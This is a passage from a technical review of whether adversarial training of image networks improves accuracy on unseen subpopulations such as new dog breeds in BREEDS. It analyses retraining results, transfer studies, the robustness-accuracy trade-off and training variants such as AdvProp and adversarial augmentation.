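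Accuracy after retraining the last layer no longer measures accuracy on unseen subpopulations, because the new layer has been trained on them. ImageNet has about 1,200 training photographs per label, so the layer is trained on over a thousand photographs of papillons. Anyone with that many labelled photographs no longer has the original problem, and could also retrain the whole network. Santurkar and colleagues found that standard networks trained from scratch on the target domain did better than those with only the last layer retrained.

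They also retrained the last layer of networks on the easier and harder splits of the labels, and the large differences in target accuracy between the splits almost disappeared. The extra accuracy lost on harder splits thus seems to come mostly from the last layer.

### Retrained accuracies on BREEDS

The table gives retrained accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals, and the change from standard training in points.

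| Task | ε | ResNet-18 | Change | ResNet-50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 0 | 76.71 ± 1.09 | | 79.32 ± 1.01 | |
| | 0.5 | 74.92 ± 1.04 | −1.79 | 80.14 ± 1.00 | +0.82 |
| | 1 | 73.35 ± 1.11 | −3.36 | 78.58 ± 0.98 | −0.74 |
| Entity-30 | 0 | 73.05 ± 1.17 | | 77.60 ± 1.17 | |
| | 0.5 | 71.34 ± 1.14 | −1.71 | 78.92 ± 1.06 | +1.32 |
| | 1 | 70.27 ± 1.17 | −2.78 | 78.63 ± 1.03 | +1.03 |
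| Living-17 | 0 | 83.38 ± 1.79 | | 85.96 ± 1.72 | |
| | 0.5 | 83.00 ± 1.89 | −0.38 | 87.22 ± 1.66 | +1.26 |
| | 1 | 80.90 ± 1.92 | −2.48 | 85.63 ± 1.73 | −0.33 |
| Non-living-26 | 0 | 73.52 ± 1.71 | | 76.58 ± 1.69 | |
| | 0.5 | 72.41 ± 1.71 | −1.11 | 78.84 ± 1.62 | +2.26 |
| | 1 | 70.61 ± 1.73 | −2.91 | 76.16 ± 1.61 | −0.42 |

At the smaller budget, ResNet-50 gained 0.8 to 2.3 points and ResNet-18 lost 0.4 to 1.8. At the larger budget, ResNet-50 kept a gain only on Entity-30, and ResNet-18 lost 2.5 to 3.4 points.

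Santurkar and colleagues write that the improvements from the defences "often" become "more pronounced" after retraining. This is true of ResNet-50 but not ResNet-18. Compared with standard training, adversarial training at the smaller budget lowered ResNet-50's target accuracy by an average of 0.4 points before retraining and raised it by an average of 1.4 points afterwards. For ResNet-18, the average loss was about 1.2 points both before and after. Santurkar and colleagues also note that adversarially trained networks on Living-17 came close to their original source accuracy after retraining. The standard ResNet-50 did too, reaching 85.96%, so most of that recovery is not due to adversarial training.

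None of the four gains for ResNet-50 exceeds its combined margin of error, although the largest, on Non-living-26, comes close (2.26 points against ±2.34). That gain is also measured against the weakest baseline, a standard ResNet-50 that may have been a poor run. The average gain of 1.4 points exceeds its margin of about ±1.0, but that margin assumes the tasks are independent, which is not quite true. Five of the eight losses for ResNet-18 exceed their combined margins, so the evidence of harm to the smaller network is stronger than the evidence of benefit to the larger one.

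For each network, Santurkar and colleagues tried 13 learning rates between 0.01 and 12 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, which makes every retrained accuracy somewhat too high. If all 13 rates were equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would add about 1.5 points on Living-17. The true inflation is probably much smaller, because all 13 were tested on the same photographs. Standard and adversarially trained networks went through the same procedure, so much of the bias should cancel when they are compared, but differences of one or two points would be more convincing if the rate had been chosen on a separate set of images.

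The other defences give a useful comparison. Each cell below has the retrained accuracy of ResNet-18 and then of ResNet-34.

| Task | Standard | Erasing | Noise | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 76.71, 78.07 | 78.10, 77.43 | 70.37, 71.50 | 65.91, 67.38 |
| Entity-30 | 73.05, 75.12 | 74.27, 74.88 | 65.62, 67.47 | 60.45, 61.65 |
| Living-17 | 83.38, 85.46 | 85.12, 85.66 | 77.31, 78.79 | 72.74, 72.77 |
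| Non-living-26 | 73.52, 74.99 | 73.91, 75.04 | 67.79, 68.07 | 61.83, 62.94 |

Erasing patches raised retrained accuracy by an average of 1.2 points for ResNet-18 and made almost no difference for ResNet-34. The networks trained with noise had been about 11.5 points behind standard networks on average, and retraining reduced this gap to 6.7 points. The stylised networks stayed almost 12 points behind.

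The partial recovery of the noise-trained networks suggests a confound. Their original last layers were fitted to noisy images, and those of the adversarially trained networks were fitted to attacked images. Santurkar and colleagues do not mention using noise or attacks when retraining the last layer. If they used ordinary photographs, the new layer had the advantage of being fitted to the kind of image used in the test, as well as to the new subpopulations.

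### Two studies of transfer to other datasets

Santurkar and colleagues consider their result consistent with two studies of transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset is the starting point for another task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared standard ImageNet networks with networks adversarially trained at nine l2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They used a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50, and transferred them to 12 datasets.

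With only the last layer retrained, the best adversarially trained network beat the best standard one on all 12 datasets. The gains ranged from less than 0.1 points on textures to 21.1 on CIFAR-100, with a gain of 14.2 on CIFAR-10, and about half were below 2.7 points. With the whole network retrained, the differences shrank to between −0.2 and +3.0 points.

These figures compare the best network and budget for each dataset. The next table keeps the architecture fixed and gives the change in accuracy, in points, from refitting only the last layer. The middle columns use the same networks and smaller budget as BREEDS. The last column shows the widest network, four times as wide as a ResNet-50, at the smallest budget.

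| Dataset | ResNet-18, ε = 0.5 | ResNet-50, ε = 0.5 | Widest network, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +16.0 | +16.2 | +15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | +12.5 | +11.5 | +10.1 |
| Aircraft | +2.7 | +4.4 | +8.0 |
| Cars | +0.1 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| Flowers | −1.8 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | −2.8 | −0.9 | +5.3 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | −1.9 | −1.0 | +2.4 |
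| Food | −2.0 | −1.3 | +4.2 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | −2.5 | −1.3 | +2.8 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | −2.8 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Textures | −4.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 |

With a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better on five datasets and worse on seven. Wherever both networks lost accuracy, ResNet-18 lost more, which is consistent with the difference between the two networks in BREEDS. Both networks did worse on Pets, the dataset closest to dog breeds. But Pets requires telling breeds apart, whereas BREEDS groups them together, and ImageNet already contains many dog breeds.

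Networks trained with budgets of about 3 did best on the two CIFAR datasets, while budgets at least ten times smaller worked best on most of the others. Salman and colleagues suggest that this is because the datasets differ in their level of detail. If a single pixel of brightness δ separates two classes, a network trained to ignore changes of size ε can't use that pixel when ε is larger than δ. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them for an ImageNet network spreads every detail over many pixels.

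To test this, they shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. On Pets, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 54.0%, while that of the one trained with ε = 1 fell from 87.8% to 70.2%. Adversarially trained features are thus much better for blurry pictures, which accounts for a large part of the main reported gains. BREEDS uses full-size photographs, where this advantage mostly disappears.

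As networks became wider, the transfer accuracy of standard ones levelled off or fell, while that of adversarially trained ones kept rising. Salman and colleagues also adversarially trained six other architectures with a perturbation budget of 3 and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. They conclude that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that adversarial training increases robustness and reduces accuracy.

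Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, varied the number of target images instead. They transferred ResNet-50s trained with an l2 budget of 3, or with l-infinity budgets of 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale, to six datasets of small images. In most comparisons, they retrained the last three blocks of layers along with the final layer. The table gives the results for the l2 network.

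| Dataset | Target images | Standard | Adversarial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 400 | 37.30 | 61.97 | +24.67 |
| | all 73,257 | 95.33 | 96.02 | +0.69 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 400 | 52.45 | 71.65 | +19.20 |
| | all 60,000 | 98.07 | 98.35 | +0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 66.84 | 71.65 | +4.81 |
| | all 50,000 | 95.36 | 95.86 | +0.50 |

The gains were large with a few hundred images and below one point with the full datasets. Retraining on BREEDS used tens of thousands of images or more per task, so its gains of one or two points roughly fit this pattern. A user with ten photographs of each new breed might gain more, but nobody has tried that on BREEDS.

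On all six datasets, retraining only the last layer gave lower accuracy than also retraining one or three blocks. A network can therefore contain useful information that its last layer cannot read out, so accuracy after retraining the last layer in BREEDS may underestimate what the earlier layers have learnt.

Utrera and colleagues note one contrary result from Ali Shafahi and colleagues, who found that an ImageNet network adversarially trained with an l-infinity budget of 5 did worse than a standard one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The type and size of the budget may explain the disagreement, since Utrera and colleagues' own network with an l-infinity budget of 8 also did worse than the standard one when they used all the CIFAR images.

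### General features or regularisation?

On an optimistic reading, adversarial training produces more general features, but the source-trained last layer combines them badly for new subpopulations. The ResNet-50 results at the smaller budget fit this reading well. On all four tasks, adversarially trained models had less error left after their last layer was retrained than standard models did, and retraining removed more error. On Living-17, the remaining error was 1.3 points lower and the removed error 3.5 points higher, so target accuracy before retraining dropped even though the features had apparently improved.

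Utrera and colleagues offer some independent support. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they estimated which training image had most influenced the network's prediction. That image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the adversarially trained network and 55.1% for the standard one. This suggests that the adversarially trained network's features group images by what they show, though the experiment tested familiar classes rather than new subpopulations.

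The ResNet-18 results don't fit the hopeful reading, because the error left after refitting grew on every task. A smaller network may not have room for features that are both robust and detailed enough. The benefit would then depend on capacity, the range of functions a network can represent. Using a larger standard network also gives a gain of similar size. After retraining, the standard ResNet-50 is on average 1.5 points more accurate than the standard ResNet-34, even though its target accuracy before retraining was lower on all four tasks.

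Another possible cause is regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) treats adversarial training as one form of regularisation. The paper proves an inequality in which stronger regularisation of the feature layers implies better relative transfer, and in its experiments robustness and transfer were sometimes negatively correlated. If regularisation is the cause, a network could gain the same benefit without becoming robust to attacks.

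The widest network of Salman and colleagues gives this view some support. With a budget of 0.01, it gained an average of 4.7 points over its standard version. Spread evenly over a full-size image, an alteration of that size changes each pixel by less than a hundredth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, so it can hardly have forced the network to use very different features. But the network half as wide lost an average of 1.0 points at the same budget, and the standard version of the widest network may have been a weak baseline. Without the widest network, the gains on seven of the 12 datasets shrink to less than one point or turn into losses.

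Utrera and colleagues found that random noise also improved transfer, though by less than adversarial training. Their noise was much weaker than the noise in BREEDS, which may explain why noise did harm there. They limited its total length to 3, against about 78 in BREEDS if the pixel scales match. The benefit of mild noise would fit regularisation, while the larger gain from adversarial training suggests that the direction of the change matters too.

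More recent work hasn't settled the question. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard image network to new datasets in seven ways, including refitting only the last layer. Robustness to attacks first rose and then fell during adaptation, whereas accuracy on new visual styles closely followed ordinary accuracy. This suggests that robustness to attacks and accuracy on new styles depend on different properties of a network, but the study did not start from an adversarially trained network.

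*The Shape of Events* (2026) includes adversarial training and noise training in a comparison across 19 datasets, with all the earlier layers completely frozen. Its standard ResNet-34 reaches only 78.0% on CIFAR-10, and the paper attributes such low figures partly to enlarging tiny images. Salman and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 scored a similar 79.6% when only the last layer was refitted but 97.2% after full retraining, so the large CIFAR gains are measured against an unusually weak baseline. Salman's networks were not completely frozen, because the averages used to normalise layer inputs could still adjust to the new data.

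*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows theoretically that an adversarially pretrained model can stay accurate under attack on new tasks that it learns from a few labelled examples, without further training. Its accuracy on unaltered data can still fall, even with unlimited pretraining data.

Several experiments on BREEDS could separate the explanations:

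- **Refit on source photographs.** Researchers would refit the last layer on unaltered source images and test on the target domain. If ResNet-50's gain appeared, the old layer's problem was that it had been fitted to attacked images, and the test subpopulations would still be unseen.
- **Match the regularisation.** They would train standard networks with stronger penalties on the weights until source accuracy fell to the level of the adversarially trained ones. Equal retrained accuracy would favour regularisation.
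- **Vary the width.** They would train wider ResNet-18s and narrower ResNet-50s at the same budget. If the gain followed the width and not the depth, that would point to capacity.
- **Hold back some target breeds.** They would refit the last layer on source images plus half of the target subpopulations and test on the other half. In Living-17, the layer could learn from the Great Pyrenees and then face the papillon.

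Of these tests, holding back some breeds from the retraining would be the most useful for the original question. If adversarially trained features are more general, a last layer fitted to a wider range of dogs should work better on the held-back breeds. Entity-13 has ten target labels per superclass, enough to repeat the test many times with a different half held back each time.

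## The cost in ordinary accuracy and variants meant to reduce it

Adversarial training lowered source accuracy in 15 of the 16 BREEDS comparisons, and a network that gets worse at recognising familiar breeds starts at a disadvantage on new ones. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. If it is, a variant that still searches for worst-case changes but doesn't lower source accuracy might do better on unseen subpopulations than ordinary adversarial training has.

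### How far relative accuracy must rise

Let S be a standard network's source accuracy, T its target accuracy and R = T/S its relative accuracy. Let S′, T′ and R′ be the same quantities after adversarial training. Since T = R·S,

$$\frac{T'}{T} = \frac{R'}{R}\cdot\frac{S'}{S}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T' > T \;\text{ exactly when }\; \frac{R'}{R} > \frac{S}{S'}.$$

Target accuracy rises only if relative accuracy grows by a larger factor than source accuracy shrinks. Suppose a standard network has 90% source accuracy and 54% target accuracy, which makes its relative accuracy 60%. If adversarial training lowers source accuracy to 87%, relative accuracy has to reach 62.1% to keep target accuracy at 54%. For ResNet-50 on Entity-30 with the smaller budget, source accuracy shrank by a factor of 1.020 and relative accuracy grew by a factor of 1.011, so target accuracy fell slightly.

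The loss in ordinary accuracy depends on the perturbation budget and the network. The networks that Salman and colleagues trained for their transfer experiments show this over a wide range, and some of them beat standard networks in those experiments. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images in per cent. The last two columns are for versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide.

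| l2 budget ε | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Twice as wide | Four times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 | 78.02 |
| 0.03 | 69.24 | 75.76 | 77.26 | 77.87 |
| 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.17 | 77.77 |
| 0.1 | 68.77 | 74.78 | 76.74 | 77.64 |
| 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 76.21 | 77.10 |
| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 | 76.52 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 | 75.51 |
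| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 | 69.67 |
| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 | 65.20 |

Budgets up to 0.05 cost at most 0.7 points, and the small gains in the wider networks are within the margin of error for a test of 50,000 images. At a budget of 1, ResNet-18 loses 7.5 points and the widest network 2.4. If source accuracy on another task shrank in the same proportions, a relative accuracy of 60% would have to rise to 67.2% for ResNet-18 but only to 61.9% for the widest network. (BREEDS has far fewer and broader classes, and its ResNet-18s lost only about 2.5 to 3.7 points at that budget.)

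### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the loss of accuracy can come from the data itself, in which case no amount of training would remove it. Their example has two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each following a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

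With p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 61.8% of the time. But the average of all 100 has a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of 0.1, so a standard classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6 (an l-infinity limit of 2η), they can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.3y to −0.3y, and the average of those features is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same attack moves x₁ from 1 to 0.4 at worst, which leaves its sign unchanged. A classifier that uses only x₁ is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack. Adversarial training pushes the classifier towards relying on x₁, which lowers ordinary accuracy by almost five points.

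No cleverer classifier escapes the conflict in this example. Let a be a classifier's error rate on inputs where x₁ is right, and b its error rate where x₁ is wrong. Its ordinary error is

$$\delta = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

After the attack on the weak features, an input with the correct x₁ looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class with a wrong x₁. The classifier gets such an input right only when it would have made a mistake on its ordinary twin, which happens with probability b. By the same argument, it gets an attacked input with a wrong x₁ right with probability a. Accuracy under the attack is therefore at most

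$$p\,b + (1-p)\,a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The theorem covers l-infinity attacks, and the example behaves differently under the l2 limits that BREEDS used. Moving 100 features by 0.6 each requires an l2 perturbation of size 6. With an l2 limit of ε, an attacker can lower the average of the weak features by only ε/10, so a classifier that uses this average has an accuracy of Φ(3 − ε). That is 99.4% for ε = 0.5 and 97.7% for ε = 1, still better than the 95% from x₁. Above ε = 1 the attacker can flip x₁, so averaging the weak features is better than using x₁ at every l2 limit.

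The conflict returns if the reliable feature has a larger scale. If x₁ took the values 10 and −10, it would be the better choice for l2 budgets between about 1.4 and 10. Photographs may well have such features, since an animal's outline can involve strong contrasts over many pixels while its fur pattern is faint. But the example then predicts no loss of accuracy below a threshold, whereas real networks seem to lose accuracy gradually as the budget grows.

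Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real data, using linear classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave them none. Standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a fairly robust classifier. Adding the weakly correlated pixels raised ordinary accuracy and lowered robustness.

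The example also shows that lower accuracy on the source domain can come with either higher or lower accuracy on the target. If the mean of the weak features is only 0.15 for a new breed, the pooled classifier's accuracy falls to 93.3%, below the 95% from the reliable feature. If instead x₁ matches the label for only 80% of the new breed and the weak features are unchanged, the adversarially trained classifier does worse than the pooled one on both domains. Nobody can tell from the source images which case applies.

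### Is the loss unavoidable?

Others blame a shortage of data or the training methods. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, constructed a problem in which the best classifier, given unlimited data, is both accurate and robust. Adversarial training still lowered ordinary accuracy when labelled examples were scarce. They mostly removed the loss by using a standard model to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then running adversarial training on these and the original labelled examples.

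In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that images from different classes in several datasets are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the usual limit on how far an attack can move an image. A dog photograph altered within that limit is still more than ε from every cat photograph, so it remains closer to its original. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest known photograph would therefore withstand every allowed attack on those photographs. Since an accurate and robust classifier exists, they attribute the observed loss of accuracy to shortcomings in current training.

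That argument proves less than it seems to, because copying the label of the photograph with the closest pixel values is a poor way to label new images. Even if a good classifier exists, it may not be possible to find it from a million photographs.

Evidence on how the amount of data affects the loss of ordinary accuracy is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with several l2 budgets on growing samples of three datasets. With few images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on MNIST, because it kept the network from fitting chance patterns in the sample. With more images, the improvement disappeared, and adversarial training then reduced accuracy. If a shortage of data fully explained the loss, one would expect adversarial training to compare better as data increased. The two accounts are compatible if standard networks need fewer images to learn to exploit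 weak features than adversarially trained networks need to find good substitutes.

The accuracies at each budget are better evidence that part of the accuracy loss is avoidable. In the example with one reliable feature, the size of the classifier makes no difference, but widening ResNet-50 fourfold cut its accuracy loss at a budget of 1 from 5.4 points to 2.4. Among the other designs that Salman and colleagues trained with a budget of 3, DenseNet-161 lost about 11 points and MNASNet, a small network made for phones, lost about 20. Even the widest network lost 12.7 points at a budget of 5, so added capacity alone hasn't eliminated the loss.

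Better training methods have also improved the trade-off without removing it. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports a method that improved on earlier adversarial training in both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. However, adjusting the method's balance between the two goals to favour robustness still lowered ordinary accuracy.

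### Separate statistics for attacked images

Tsipras and colleagues trained on unaltered images as well as attacked ones, but ordinary accuracy still fell. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Cihang Xie and colleagues (2019) traced part of the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs using their mean and spread in the current batch. Their method, AdvProp, keeps separate statistics for unaltered and attacked images but shares nearly all the other weights.

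Suppose some feature has a mean of 0 on unaltered images and 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A mixed batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Normalising it puts the unaltered images around −0.71 and the attacked ones around 0.71, and the next layer has to deal with both groups using the same weights. With separate statistics, both groups are centred on zero. The training loss adds the two parts,

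$$L(\theta_{\text{main}}, x, y) + \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta_{\text{aux}}, x+\delta, y),$$

where θ_main and θ_aux differ only in their normalisation. At test time the network uses the main statistics and drops the others.

AdvProp is meant to improve recognition rather than defend against attacks. On EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, it raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points, lowered the corruption error on ImageNet-C by 6.5 points, and raised accuracy by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on stylised images. Most of the gain on ImageNet-A would be expected from the gain in ordinary accuracy. Among strong standard models, ImageNet-A accuracy rises so steeply with ordinary accuracy that a 0.7-point improvement would predict a gain of at least 5.6 points.

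None of these tests used held-out subpopulations. AdvProp is still the most promising variant by the break-even condition, because a method that raises source accuracy can improve target accuracy even if relative accuracy falls a little. The ResNets in BREEDS use batch normalisation, so testing AdvProp on them would need no new architecture.

### Alterations with a simpler structure

Qixun Wang and colleagues instead changed how the images are altered, and their structured variants beat both standard and ordinary adversarial training on DomainBed. They had found that networks trained with a separate attack on each image handle only small alterations, while those trained with one alteration shared by many images handle large ones better. A shared alteration has to harm many images at once, so it can't exploit the details of any one photograph and is more like a change of camera or drawing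 style.

One of their variants builds each alteration by combining a few common patterns. The other restricts the alteration to a low-rank matrix, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. In one 224-by-224-pixel colour channel, an unrestricted alteration has 50,176 independent numbers. A rank-10 alteration has at most 4,480, too few to produce most patterns of fine, irregular noise.

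The test domains in DomainBed contain the same classes as the training domains but in other styles or places, such as drawings instead of photographs. The gains therefore concern how pictures look rather than which kinds of object they show. A new dog breed is a less uniform change than a new drawing style, since a papillon differs from a bloodhound in ears, coat and build. It isn't clear that a few common patterns could imitate such a change.

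### Adversarial augmentation under several shifts at once

Adversarial augmentation takes the idea further from its origins by creating new training images that may differ substantially from the old ones. The method ADA starts from a photograph x₀ and searches for an image x that maximises

$$L(\theta, x, y) - \gamma\, c(x, x_0),$$

where c is the distance between the two images in the network's own features. There is no fixed budget. The weight γ sets the price of moving away from x₀, and the network then trains on the new images together with the originals. A second version, ME-ADA, also favours images that leave the network uncertain.

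Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, included both in a test of 26 methods. They used five datasets with labelled attributes, such as the colour of a shape, the lighting of a toy or the hair colour of a person. They chose which combinations of attributes appeared in training to create spurious correlations, rare attribute values, unseen attribute values and mixtures of these. They also used three real-world datasets of wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue samples. The table gives average accuracy over all the shifts for ResNet-18s with and without pretraining on ImageNet.

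| Training | Attribute datasets, from scratch | Attribute datasets, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.43 | 81.53 | 53.91 | 61.64 |
| ADA | 62.98 | 80.20 | 52.88 | 69.71 |
| ME-ADA | 62.37 | 78.33 | 53.79 | 66.41 |
| Random edits (RandAugment) | 71.47 | 85.28 | 51.94 | 68.29 |
| Preselected edits (AutoAugment) | 69.65 | 85.85 | 52.15 | 70.29 |

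ADA made little difference in three of the four columns and gained 8.1 points in the last. AutoAugment, which applies ordinary edits such as rotations and colour changes, gained slightly more in that column without searching for the worst case. On the attribute datasets, ordinary edits beat adversarial augmentation by 5 to 9 points. The worst-case search seems to add little beyond what simpler variety in the training images provides.

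Of the recent studies, this one comes closest to testing unseen subpopulations. A classifier trained on shapes that are never blue and then tested on blue ones faces a subpopulation missing from its training data. But unlike the target images in BREEDS, the test sets mix seen and unseen values equally. The averages in the table also combine results for unseen values with results for the other shifts, so they don't isolate the effect on unseen values. And a new colour or lighting condition is a much simpler change than a new breed.

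The training sets were also tiny, with 96 to 1,080 images for unseen values in four of the five attribute datasets and 500 toy photographs in the fifth. Such small sets favour any method that adds variety. Pretraining also makes the comparison less clear, because ImageNet contains many people with the hair colours that the researchers had removed.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with others. This conflicts with *Change is Hard*, where gains under spurious correlations did not extend to unseen attributes. The methods may explain part of the difference. General edits to images were the most successful in the newer study, while the gains in *Change is Hard* came mostly from methods that rebalance groups, which can't help with unseen groups.

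### Bird sounds recorded under changed conditions

The most favourable recent result comes from audio. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on recordings made by pointing a microphone at a particular bird, then tested them on recordings from fixed sensors in the field, with wind, traffic and several species calling at once. The networks work on spectrograms, which are images showing a sound's energy at each frequency over time.

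Their training loss has two parts,

$$L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta), f_{\theta+v}(x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered recording. The second penalises the network for changing its answer when an attack δ alters the spectrogram, and λ sets the balance between the two. The small change v to the network's weights is chosen to raise the loss, which favours solutions that don't depend on exact weights. The attack is computed in a single step to save time, and its size is limited in the l-infinity norm.

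The score is average precision, calculated for each species and then averaged over species, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows scores on four of the seven test sets, and the overall mean, for ConvNeXt, a network with a standard design, and AudioProtoPNet, a network that compares each sound with learnt examples.

| Test set | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
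|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER (very noisy) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SSW | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| UHH | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| NBP | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mean of all seven | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

These are gains of about 8% and 10.5% on the ordinary scores. A second version, which attacks the network's internal features instead of its answers, gained less on average. The gains tended to be larger where the field recordings differed more from the training recordings, with rank correlations of 0.43 for the version in the table and 0.75 for the other. Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.79 with only seven test sets.

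Heinrich and colleagues take the result as a sign that adversarial training can improve robustness without reducing ordinary performance. But the "clean" recordings in their study are unattacked recordings from the field, so the scores on them correspond to target accuracy in BREEDS. These scores show that the method passed the break-even point on this task, but not whether performance fell on new recordings like those used in training.

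The shift also favours adversarial training. The researchers trained each network only on the species in its test set, so that unseen classes could not affect the comparison. The recordings differ mostly in microphone, distance and background noise, and these differences resemble the image corruptions on which adversarial training does best. The ordinary networks were trained without either the attacks or the worst-case changes to the weights, so some of the gain may come from the weight changes. A test closer to the question of unseen breeds would leave a regional dialect of a species' song out of training and use it only at test time.

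### The trade-off during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues found that robustness to attacks first rose and then fell during fine-tuning, which shows when the trade-off appears. They started with an image network trained on 14 million ImageNet pictures and adapted it to new datasets with ordinary, not adversarial, training. As it trained, they repeatedly attacked it with l-infinity changes of up to 1 on the 0–255 scale.

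On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for most of the methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' example if the network first uses strong features and later adds weak ones that raise accuracy slightly but are easy to attack.

Robustness fell more steeply on datasets that require fine distinctions. On Stanford Dogs, where the task is to tell breeds apart, it dropped sharply as accuracy approached its final level, while on CIFAR-10 it stayed fairly stable. Telling apart the broader classes in BREEDS may depend less on fine, fragile details.

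Li and colleagues also adapt the example to argue mathematically that updating more weights makes a model easier to attack. But they treat one feature counted twice as two independent features. Doubling every weight of a linear classifier changes none of its answers, so in their model full fine-tuning should leave robustness unchanged. Their case for a link between fine-tuning method and robustness therefore depends on their experiments, which covered 231 models.

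They found no such conflict when they fine-tuned networks on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on other styles of the same objects. Performance on the new styles levelled off instead of falling steeply. Their score for performance on the new styles averaged 61% when they trained only the last layer and 73% when they trained the whole network. If unseen breeds behave like new styles in this respect, the weak features that adversarial training removes do little harm under the shift, and removing them lowers source accuracy with no benefit on the target.
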